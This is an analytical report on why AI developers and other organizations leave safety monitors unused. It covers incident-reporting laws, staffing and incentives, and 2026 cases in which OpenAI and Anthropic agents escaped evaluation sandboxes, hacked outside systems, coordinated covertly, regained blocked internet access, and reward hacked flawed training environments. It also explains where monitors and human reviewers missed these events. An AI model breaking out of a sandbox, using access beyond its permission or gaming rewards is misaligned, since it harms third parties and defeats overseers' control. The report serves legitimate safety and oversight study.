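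There is a good argument for the states' approach. ASRS receives voluntary reports from individuals, mostly about their own slips, and excludes accidents and crimes from its protection. A large company that has caused serious harm has a weaker claim to forgiveness, and the public may want the authorities to act on what they learn. But a company deciding whether to report will then compare two risks. If R is the cost of reporting, q the chance that the incident comes out anyway, and S the total cost if it comes out after the company has stayed silent, a purely self-interested company reports when:

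R < q × S

The waiver in aviation makes R negative because filing a report benefits the pilot. The American AI laws raise S by fining companies for silence. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a $1 million fine adds only $100,000 to the expected cost of silence. Even the full fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a large developer, which SB 53 defines as one with more than $500 million in revenue. Lawsuits, lost customers and bad publicity could easily matter more, and they raise both R and S.

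An AI incident can expose a company to legal risk. The Next Web reports that 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the Hugging Face breach, and that Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena. OpenAI nevertheless published a detailed account of the breach. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also asked the state to strengthen that law, which it had opposed. So legal exposure does not always keep a company quiet. But Hugging Face was a victim with its own evidence, so the breach was likely to come out even if OpenAI had said nothing. Public cases also can't show how often fear keeps companies quiet, because they exclude the incidents that companies successfully hide.

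The reporting deadlines in both state laws run from when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. New York makes this a little harder by counting from when the company has enough facts for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. The FAA's rule is stricter, because its 10 days can start when a pilot should have known. Under the state laws, a company worried about liability might prefer a weak monitor to a strong one, so the reporting rules could be one reason monitoring tools go unused.

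The number of reports these laws have produced is not yet public. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's online portal for reporting incidents but gives no count. California must publish anonymized totals every year from January 2027, and New York must do so from January 2028. Because the definition of an incident is so narrow, a total of zero could mean either that no qualifying incidents occurred or that developers failed to find or report them.

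The AI Incident Database, a voluntary public archive of harms and near misses, accepts submissions from anyone but relies heavily on news coverage, so an event that stays inside a company is unlikely to reach it. California may widen its own rules. After the incidents of 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

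### Two incidents that authorities learned of late

In two cases from 2026, developers told the authorities affected by an AI incident about it roughly twelve weeks after it happened. In June an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been given the task of researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of public models. In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

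A company can report an incident late because it doesn't know about it or because it knows and waits to report it. Fear of disclosure can directly cause only the second kind of delay. The table separates the two as far as the published dates allow.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer knew | By 12 August | After about 18 September |
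| Developer told the authority | 10 September | 7 October |
| Time before the developer knew | At most 54 days | At least 62 days |
| Time from knowing to telling | At least 29 days | At most 19 days |

The Medicare dates come from emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. OpenAI did not write to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until about a month later. It told the agency that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. It had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records.

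Late detection therefore accounts for up to 65% of the 83 days before OpenAI told the agency. The remaining month is harder to excuse. Australia's prime minister said that disclosure took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have applied to this breach, because it injured nobody and fell far short of a catastrophe. If they had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have missed California's by two weeks and New York's by nearly four.

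Fear of the reaction could explain that month, but so could the work of sorting and checking a large batch of old cases, and the released messages don't show which it was. OpenAI's email did offer the agency a briefing and supporting evidence, which a company trying to hide something would not do. But the email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia did not notice it for almost 36 hours. Word took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator, so the government's own channels added to the delay.

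Most of the delay in the Philadelphia case came before Anthropic knew about the false tip. The company had asked its model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model filled in a form, suggesting that it might have information about a killing. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Two days later, it published a report on this and similar incidents.

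The date of detection is less certain because it is secondhand. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If that is right, detection took at least 62 of the 81 days, or about three-quarters of the delay, and the company then told the police within 19 days. The police had not noticed anything either, because their tip system had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to detectives.

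Anthropic apparently took much longer to discover the incident than to disclose it. The same may be true of OpenAI, although it could have known of the breach before 12 August. This gives some reason to doubt that fear of disclosure was the main cause of the delays. It could still have been if the companies were slow to look because they feared what they would find, but there is no evidence of that here. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the time between discovery and disclosure, which was at least 29 days in the Medicare case and at most 19 in the Philadelphia case.

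### Channels for employees

SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers whether they report a problem inside the company or to the authorities, but it mainly covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who finds a dangerous agent while building something else may therefore have less protection than a colleague on the safety team.

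Large developers must also give those employees an anonymous internal channel and update them every month on the investigation. The anonymity addresses fear of management, and the updates the belief that reporting is pointless. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even the leading developers' published policies contained little about what happens after a report, so the updates could matter more than the anonymity.

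There is almost no public evidence on whether employees use these channels. California exempts both whistleblower reports and incident reports from its public records law. OpenAI has said that its employees report incidents involving coding agents, but it has not said how many reports they file. A low number would be hard to interpret, because employees could be afraid to report, they could have a narrow idea of what counts as an incident, or the agents could rarely misbehave.

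A company could separate these explanations with the hospital inspectors' method. It would sample incidents that reviewers had confirmed in the logs, then check how many the employees involved had seen and how many of those they had reported. When an employee saw an incident but did not report it, an outside researcher could ask why and keep the answer from management. OpenAI already has the records to start, because it has compared its employees' reports with its monitor's alerts.

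## Do organizations lack the people, money and authority to use the tools?

An engineer who trusts a monitor and finds it easy to use still needs time to read its alerts and permission to stop an agent. If organizations leave safety tools unused because they lack capacity, those with more resources should use the tools more, and use should rise when an organization adds staff or money.

### What practitioners say they lack

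More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners describe severely understaffed teams. Companies assign software engineers and data scientists to building models first, which leaves few people with the skills to test those models for fairness. Designers, user researchers and policy specialists are also scarce, and their jobs are often insecure.

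Product teams set the schedule, which leaves little time for evaluation. Participants in Lancaster et al. (2024) and Smith et al. (2025) said that deadlines limited them to superficial bias checks when they could have done deeper ones. Leaders often resist proposals for checks that would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said this resistance led colleagues to avoid responsible AI and choose work with better support.

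Deng and colleagues cite early papers, including Rakova et al. (2021), as evidence that responsible AI work had low priority and insecure posts, and that people preferred better-resourced work. Studies from 2024 and 2025 still report that responsible AI has far fewer staff than core development, although companies have created more specialist posts.

Startups have the most difficulty using these tools. In Crockett et al. (2021), people at small businesses and startups knew they should check their models for bias, but the pressure to survive left little time for it. Large technology companies at least had dedicated teams.

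A count of papers shows how common a complaint is, but not how large the shortage is, since staff in almost any department would tell an interviewer they need more people.

For *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (2025), Viganò, Hauser and colleagues interviewed 11 people in Switzerland in 2024 and then held a workshop with 13 participants. They sorted the barriers to implementing responsible AI into five groups.

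| Barrier | What the interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Economic | No dedicated budget, underestimated costs, and profits lost when a check restricts a project |
| Structural and procedural | Responsibility spread across legal, IT and other teams, with little involvement from top management |
| Conceptual and technical | Uncertainty about what words such as "transparency" mean in daily work, and a lack of usable metrics |
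| Cultural and behavioural | A habit of waiting to see what other companies do |
| Regulatory | Vague EU rules, and doubt about which rules would apply in Switzerland |

Interviewees mentioned economic problems most often. However, several of them worked for consultancies or a compliance provider. These interviewees probably know many companies' problems, but they also benefit when companies spend more on responsible AI.

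A larger survey found a different order of obstacles. For the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), the privacy professionals' association IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024. The most common difficulties in delivering AI governance were poor understanding of AI and of the organization's obligations, each reported by 49%. Too few resources were a problem for 37%, budget constraints for 32% and a lack of qualified staff for 31%. Fewer (28%) said that governance technology was missing or ineffective.

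Only 10% of respondents reported a lack of board support, so at least 22% reported budget constraints without also reporting this problem. A board can support AI governance by approving a policy, which costs almost nothing.

Authority was a problem too. About 35% said that people responsible for AI governance lacked representation at senior levels, and 44% said the lack of a clear mandate made it harder to report on their work. Someone without authority can read a monitor's alerts but may have to persuade a product manager before stopping an agent.

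### Richer hospitals check their AI more

American hospitals provide better evidence because they have reported both what they do and what they lack. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyzed a national survey that 2,174 hospitals answered in 2024. Many used predictive AI, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of returning to hospital. The hospitals reported how many of these models they had tested for accuracy and bias on their own patients' data, and how many they monitored after deployment.

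Among hospitals that used predictive models, 53% monitored most or all of them. About 47% did all three checks on most or all of their models, and 33% did none of the three on that many.

Government figures for the same year are much higher. According to Healthcare Dive, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI evaluated it for accuracy, 74% evaluated it for bias, and 79% monitored or evaluated it after implementation. These figures are probably higher because they include hospitals that checked only some of their models. If so, about a quarter of hospitals (79% − 53%) monitored some of their models but not most.

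In an earlier study led by Nong, hospitals were more likely to test models on their own data if they had high operating margins, belonged to a group of hospitals or had developed models themselves, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. One would expect this pattern if capacity matters, and it doesn't depend on staff's opinions of their own budgets.

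The pattern doesn't prove that money leads hospitals to test, because profitable hospitals may also be better managed or more worried about lawsuits. Nong's team suggested that hospitals might skip testing because of its cost or a lack of technical skill. They also suggested that hospitals might underestimate the harm, have no financial reason to test, or believe that nobody requires it. Extra money would not remove these last three reasons.

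Published guidance may not suit poorer hospitals. Hussein, Zink and colleagues reviewed 22 frameworks for governing AI in healthcare and found that they often assume extensive resources. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* finds too little evidence to judge whether poorer Chinese hospitals could afford AI over its lifetime. Staff time also matters, because a hospital that gives the job of monitoring AI to an already busy nurse fills the post without adding capacity. The paper recommends recording the time staff spend reviewing and correcting the AI's work, and separating protected time from work added to their existing duties.

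### Absorptive capacity

Money may not help much if nobody in the organization understands what to buy. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use the title term for a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that this ability depends largely on the related knowledge a firm already has. In one study they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did, partly because they better understood the underlying concepts.

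A security team that has investigated break-ins has a similar advantage with an AI monitor. It already knows what a useful log contains and whom to call at night, so it only has to learn what is specific to AI agents. A company without such a team has to learn all of this at once.

Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can gain this ability just by hiring people or consultants, because some of the knowledge it needs is specific to the firm. A consultant might flag a command as suspicious, for example, without knowing that the finance department runs it at the end of every month. One expert is not enough either, because colleagues need some background to understand what the expert tells them.

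A firm that neglects a fast-moving field can also fall permanently behind, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout. It misses the signs that the field has become important, and catching up grows more expensive. A firm needs some absorptive capacity to recognize that it needs more. This could explain why some companies never look for an AI monitor, even a free one.

The survey and hospital results fit this theory fairly well. Respondents to IAPP's survey named poor understanding more often than tight budgets. Hospitals that build their own models presumably learn to test them in the process, although they may also have more money. But Cohen and Levinthal were writing about knowledge that helps a firm innovate and make profits. A firm has less reason to build expertise whose main benefit is to protect other people.

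Overworked staff also lack time to learn, which leaves them short of skills. *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) reports that heavy administrative duties limit workers' ability to learn systematically about AI or its governance.

### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, explain how an organization can lose its skills while its results appear to improve. They conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries such as chemicals, cars and telecommunications, and modeled what they saw. Output depends on the hours people work and the capability of the process, meaning how much each hour produces. Time spent on training, maintenance and better methods raises capability, but only after a delay. Without that time, capability gradually declines.

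Managers who need more output can ask people to work longer. When people can't work any longer, they skip improvement work. Output rises immediately because they have more time for their main task, but the damage appears later. They then have to work even harder to meet their targets, which leaves even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Suppose a team has 200 hours a month to review a monitor's alerts. It can use some of those hours to improve the process, for instance by reducing false alarms, training reviewers or adapting the monitor to new agents. Capability starts at 1 alert per hour:

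alerts reviewed = hours spent reviewing × capability

next month's capability = 0.95 × this month's capability + 0.001 × hours spent improving

If the team spends 50 hours a month on improvement, it gains 0.05 in capability (50 × 0.001) and loses the same amount, so it reviews 150 alerts every month. The table compares this with a team that stops spending time on improvement.

| Month (all figures invented) | Alerts reviewed with 50 improvement hours | Alerts reviewed with none |
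|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 200 |
| 4 | 150 | 171 |
| 7 | 150 | 147 |
| 12 | 150 | 114 |

The team that neglects improvement drops below 150 alerts a month in month seven, but it still reviews 1,839 alerts over the year, compared with 1,800 for the other team. A manager who looked only at annual totals would conclude that improvement was a waste of time, even though the team that neglected it reviews 24% fewer alerts than the other team in month twelve.

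Getting out of the trap is slow. If the neglectful team goes back to 50 improvement hours in month 13, its output drops to 81 alerts, compared with 108 if it carries on as before. Its output stays below what it would have been without the change until month 17, and takes 30 months from the change to get back to 135 alerts, 90% of the original level. Many managers would abandon the change before then.

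Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from the early gains. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, pressure from managers produces six more hours of work per person per week. Two come from shorter breaks and less web browsing, and four from dropping improvement work. Managers who can't see the difference credit their tough policy with all six hours, three times its real effect. When output later falls, they are likely to blame staff for being lazy and increase the pressure.

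The size of the problem depends on how quickly capability declines. At 1% a month instead of 5%, the team that stopped improving would stay above 150 alerts until month 30. Repenning and Sterman expect improvements to fade faster where products and people change often, which suggests that capability would decline quickly in AI monitoring, since developers frequently replace their models. Their evidence comes mostly from factories and product development, though *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to child abuse, a bridge collapse and American health care. An AI company would need its own time records to learn whether the same thing was happening to its monitoring team.

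### Cannot pay or will not pay

A company lacks the means to use a monitor if it can't afford one, but if it spends the money on something else, it has an incentive problem that more money wouldn't necessarily fix. The studies in Deng and colleagues' review contain more evidence of incentive problems than of a lack of means, because the most common complaint in them is about priority. Teams are often understaffed because leaders direct new posts to product development, so the lack of capacity that staff experience is their employer's decision. A lack of means also doesn't easily explain why the leading AI developers, which have ample money, missed misbehaviour by their own agents.

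One reason for weak incentives is that much of the benefit goes to outsiders. Suppose a monitor costs $300,000 a year to run. Each year there is a 2% chance that the company's agents will cause $50 million of damage, and the monitor would prevent half of such incidents:

expected damage prevented = 0.02 × $50 million × 0.5 = $500,000 a year

A monitor that costs $300,000 a year and prevents $500,000 a year in damage is worth running if everyone's losses count. But a company that would bear only a fifth of that damage saves $100,000 a year, so it would lose $200,000 a year by running the monitor. A company ten times as rich would lose the same amount.

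Another reason tools go unused is that nobody sees the accidents they prevent. If the annual risk of an incident is 2%, a company with no monitor has about a 90% chance (0.98^5) of going five years without an incident. A manager who cancelled the monitor would save $1.5 million over that period and would probably never have to explain the decision. A manager who kept it would have no visible result to justify the expense. Repenning and Sterman's article "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened" takes its title from a remark by an engineer at a car company. They found that most organizations reward people who rescue a project in crisis more than people who prevent the crisis.

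Competition adds to the pressure to skip checks. If one developer spends a month testing a product and its rival does not, the rival reaches customers first. Both might prefer everyone to test, but neither wants to be the only one testing. One of the Swiss interviewees said a business manager who badly wanted a project to go ahead might look for ways around the checks.

Everson and colleagues' hospital survey contains signs of both a trade-off between care and speed and a lack of resources. Of the hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models, 40% already used generative AI in their patient record systems and another 40% planned to within a year. Of those that did only one of the checks, 61% already used it. However, only 28% of hospitals that did none of the checks used it, presumably because many of them lacked the resources for either the checks or generative AI.

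Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues* reports that 46% of nearly 1,000 business leaders in Grant Thornton's 2026 survey named governance or compliance barriers among the causes of disappointing AI results, but only 11% said that risk and compliance was the function that most needed attention. This gap suggests neglect of a known problem, although some leaders may have meant that compliance rules were slowing their projects down, and they would probably not want more of them.

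The distinction between means and priority also leaves out people who wrongly believe they lack the means. A team at British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, stopped the plant from burning off unwanted butane. The work took two weeks, cost $5,000 and saved $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known about the problem and its solution for eight years, and most of the equipment was already on site. Repenning and Sterman attribute the delay to the staff's belief that they had no time or resources for improvement and could not make a difference. A shortage of money doesn't explain the delay, and the benefits didn't go only to outsiders, because the refinery itself gained from the repair.

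### Customers, insurers and expected rules

Customer demand can lead companies to take these risks into account. Deng and colleagues cite Gutierrez Lopez and Halford (2025) and Schor et al. (2024), in which work on explaining AI decisions gained support inside companies once they saw that customers wanted it. In the invented example, suppose a customer whose contract brings in $250,000 of profit a year insists on monitoring. The monitor's value to the company then rises from $100,000 to $350,000, which is more than the monitor costs.

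However, customers mainly ask for what protects them. A bank that buys a lending model may need to explain the model's decisions to applicants and regulators, but it has less reason to ask whether the developer's experimental agents could break into a third party's website.

A customer may also see only whether a supplier owns a tool. Metcalf et al. (2019) and Mittal et al. (2024) describe organizations that sometimes adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harm. Pressure from customers can lead more suppliers to acquire tools without using them, unless customers ask for evidence of what suppliers do with the results.

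Insurance could make the value of a monitor visible every year. In the example, the company's share of the damage is $10 million, so an insurer would expect to pay out $200,000 a year without the monitor and $100,000 with it. The insurer could offer a discount of up to $100,000, which the manager could report as a saving from keeping the monitor. But the discount wouldn't cover the monitor's $300,000 cost. It would also reflect only losses that the company would otherwise bear itself, so it would give the company no reason to prevent the other $40 million of damage. The insurer would also need evidence that monitors reduce claims, which is hard to collect when accidents are rare.

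Expected regulation can address losses that fall outside the company by making the company pay for them or take precautions. Practitioners often cite the risk of breaking present or future rules when they ask their leaders for resources. According to Deng and colleagues, this works particularly well in organizations with established legal and compliance departments. This argument is weaker when companies doubt that anyone will enforce the rules, as they may if the responsible agency is short of staff.

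The Swiss interviews suggest that expected rules can also delay action. The people Viganò and colleagues interviewed in 2024 did not know whether their companies would have to follow the EU's AI Act or a Swiss version of it. Such a company might wait before buying tools that the final rules could make unnecessary. Expected regulation is therefore more likely to increase the use of tools when companies know roughly what it will require.

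### When organizations added money or staff

Funding for AI governance is common. *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a survey by the audit firm Schellman of 525 professionals in the United States. Ninety percent of organizations had allocated money to AI governance, but only 27% described their programmes as fully mature, so at least 63% had funding without a fully mature programme. The reason for this gap is unclear, because the amounts may have been small or recent and each respondent could decide what "mature" meant.

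Repenning and Sterman describe a company that spent millions on a new product development process. It bought better design software and required engineers to use project management software. In most cases the effort had little impact. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers, but the engineers said they never had time to take the training courses and had to learn the tools while doing their normal work.

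A 1991 study found that the chemical company Du Pont spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the leaders of its industry, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Earlier cost cuts had reduced planned maintenance, so machines broke down more often and mechanics spent their time on urgent repairs.

Du Pont then used a simulation game to teach staff why planned maintenance makes results worse before improving them. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, but rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

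The Lima refinery later introduced the same programme. Its maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers persisted because the game had prepared them for this. Among other gains, regular maintenance eventually made the refinery's online analyzers more reliable. These analyzers, which monitor the process and help operators adjust the flow of products, had been working 75% of the time, and people did not trust them. After the programme they worked 97% of the time, people trusted them, and operators used them to make adjustments in real time.

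These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The Du Pont plants were not a random sample, and the more capable ones may have adopted the programme first. Lima's staff were also trying to save their refinery, which BP had announced it would close. Many of the Lima figures come from people involved in the programme.

In AI, the growth in specialist posts since 2023 has coincided with greater use of responsible AI toolkits. Deng and colleagues cite Voria et al., who found that fairness testing had become a habit for some developers, especially where their organizations helped them learn the toolkits. Some companies judge employees partly on good documentation, and practitioners have kept up this laborious work as a result. Both changes give employees a reason and the means to spend time on the tools. But companies that pay for training and reward documentation probably also have leaders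 who care more about the work, so these studies can't separate the effect of resources from that of leaders' attention.

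## Why did leading AI developers miss what their own monitoring could have caught?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations' computer systems during safety tests. Both companies had money and skilled staff, and both already ran monitors on other work. Meta said its models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a similar incident from its own tests of an Anthropic model.

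The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which measure how well a model can attack computers. Developers run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the model away from real systems.

Most of the evidence about the monitoring comes from the companies themselves. METR and Redwood Research studied how OpenAI's agents behaved, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards, the quality of its investigation or its planned fixes. Anthropic has agreed to a METR investigation with wider access. For now, claims about what a monitor would have caught rest on each company's tests of its own tools.

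### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI acknowledged its incident on 21 July. Anthropic began reviewing its own evaluations on 23 July, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents in which a Claude model gained access to another organization's systems. The earliest dated from April.

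Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments. A misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic had left internet access open, and neither company knew. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

Anthropic needed only two days to find incidents that had been in its records for up to nearly four months, so the difficulty of searching can't explain why it hadn't looked earlier. It had the transcripts and a way to search them, but apparently had no reason to suspect a problem until OpenAI's disclosure.

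The company had done some checking. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but generally it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The three incidents involved only six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and a sample can easily miss events that rare. If reviewers pick a share s of the runs at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the six is:

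1 − (1 − s)^6

| Share of runs reviewed | Chance that the sample includes at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 40% | 95% |

Anthropic did not give the size of its sample. These are also best cases, because they assume that a reviewer who sees a break-in will recognize it.

Reviewing transcripts after a run also can't stop it, and these runs were long enough to stop. Anthropic reported in September that each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. Even a monitor that took an hour to raise an alert could have prevented most of that work.

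The July search missed a set of transcripts that Anthropic came across in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The January incident, the oldest of the four, had gone unnoticed for at least six months, and it came to light because Anthropic was preparing for an outside investigation.

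### Measuring full ability without live monitoring

The models in these tests ran without the monitoring that Anthropic uses on released models, and without its classifiers, which are automated detectors that can block a request or a response. Anthropic said it removes these safeguards to measure what the underlying model can do. A classifier that blocks a model's attacks would hide the ability the test is meant to measure. OpenAI gave the same reason for its own tests.

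Anthropic also wrote that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour. This is true, but leaving them on would also have stopped the test. When Anthropic later ran the classifiers from several released models on the transcripts, they reacted within the first 7,000 tokens (short pieces of text), probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. Even when the company showed them only the model's actions, they flagged more than 40% of the steps in each transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

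However, a monitor can watch a test without blocking the attacks that are part of it. The developer could let the model attack anything inside the sandbox and end the run only if the model reached something outside. Ending the run then would not hide the model's ability, because a run that has left the sandbox no longer measures what the developer intended. If a test should have no internet access, the monitor doesn't have to judge whether an outside connection looks malicious, since any such connection means something has gone wrong.

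Live monitoring could still distort the results somewhat. If a model would solve 60% of the tasks and the monitor wrongly ends 5% of the runs at random, the measured score falls to 57% (0.60 × 0.95) unless the developer repeats those runs. A model might also behave differently if it noticed the monitor, although it would have little to notice before an intervention if the monitor read a copy of the log from outside the sandbox. The danger is greater in training, where a model could learn to avoid detection if doing so were rewarded. Anthropic modified the training version of its new classifier for this reason.

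Anthropic has resumed its internal cybersecurity evaluations, still without the safeguards that would block the attacks, because those would prevent it from measuring a model's full ability. The evaluations now run with a live classifier that checks for attempts to leave the sandbox, which shows that measuring full ability never required going without live monitoring.

The choice of monitor matters too, since one that Anthropic already used to check transcripts afterwards would have missed one of the incidents.

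### Where OpenAI's monitors were running

OpenAI had invested heavily in chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these monitors covered many of its most advanced training runs and "a significant majority" of its internal coding-agent use before the incident. But they did not run on the evaluations from which the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute about its monitoring concerned only coding agents, so it did not reveal this gap.

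OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the company's reason for the gap. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest because they could combine a capable model with tools, sensitive systems and network access. A model in a sealed sandbox presumably looked safer, since it should not have been able to reach sensitive systems or the internet. If so, OpenAI's choice of where to monitor depended on the sandbox working.

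OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This strongly suggests that monitoring could have helped, but OpenAI was describing its late-August system, which it had improved using what it learned from the incident to better recognize this kind of behaviour. The July version might have raised the alert later or missed the behaviour. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already received some alerts.

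### Alerts that did not end the tests

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools detected | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The significance had still not reached the leaders of incident response by early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
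| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage that agents had caused | Staff took the affected service offline and rebuilt it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, which had taken place from 11 to 13 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the evaluation |
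| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking their agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | – | OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role |

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. Agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, and staff connected it to the break-in when they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. No alert in OpenAI's account identified the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

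The alert of 27 June is the hardest to blame on a bad tool. The tool worked, and the people who investigated the alert traced it to the right evaluation. They then let the run continue, and the break-in happened two weeks later. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons. They may have taken the activity for part of the exercise, since signs of hacking look normal in a test of hacking.

Stopping that run might not have prevented the break-in. On 5 July OpenAI responded more forcefully, but agents regained internet access within a day after the evaluations resumed. Its responders had treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it. They had not yet understood that the agents were cooperating outside their assigned tasks, although another team had seen signs of this in May. Hospital staff made a comparable mistake when they saw an infection as part of an illness rather than as harm to report.

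OpenAI accepts slightly more blame in its blog post than in its technical report, both published on 26 August. The report concedes that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says that they should have. The post also names weaknesses in how the company escalated early warnings as a contributing cause. According to the technical report, agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incidents, so each team can easily assume that another is responsible.

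### Correct flags that reviewers dismissed

Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company trains models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Some of the task environments have flaws that let the model earn the reward by cheating. Automated monitors flag suspect environments, and a person decides whether each flag is right.

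Workload probably contributed. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for roughly a month and rebuilt the review process. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of those in use and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

False alarms should be less of a problem here than for a monitor of agents' actions, because flaws in one out of ten environments are far more common than harmful actions by a well-behaved agent. But Anthropic doesn't say how many flags its reviewers received, how many were correct, or how long they spent on each, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers had too much work, had learned to distrust the monitor, or had a reason to keep environments in use.

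The dismissed flags may have had serious consequences. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to see how they would affect its behavior. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, while Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. This supports the company's suspicion that gaps in its quality control contributed to the real incidents, though it doesn't link any particular dismissed flag to them.

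Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects the people who build the environments to help make the monitors more precise. Facebook had success with a similar arrangement when it sent bug reports to the developers who had just written the code.

### What the companies changed

Both companies extended live monitoring to the work they had left out, and both stopped some of their research while they did so.

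| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Internal cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | All reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the newer Astra models |
| What happens after a serious alert | The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person | Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |
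| Paused evaluations | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | The evaluation behind the incident, and other work until it met new security rules |
| Paused training | Higher-risk environments for several weeks | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold in late August |
| Computing cost of monitoring | No figure in its August account | Roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models |

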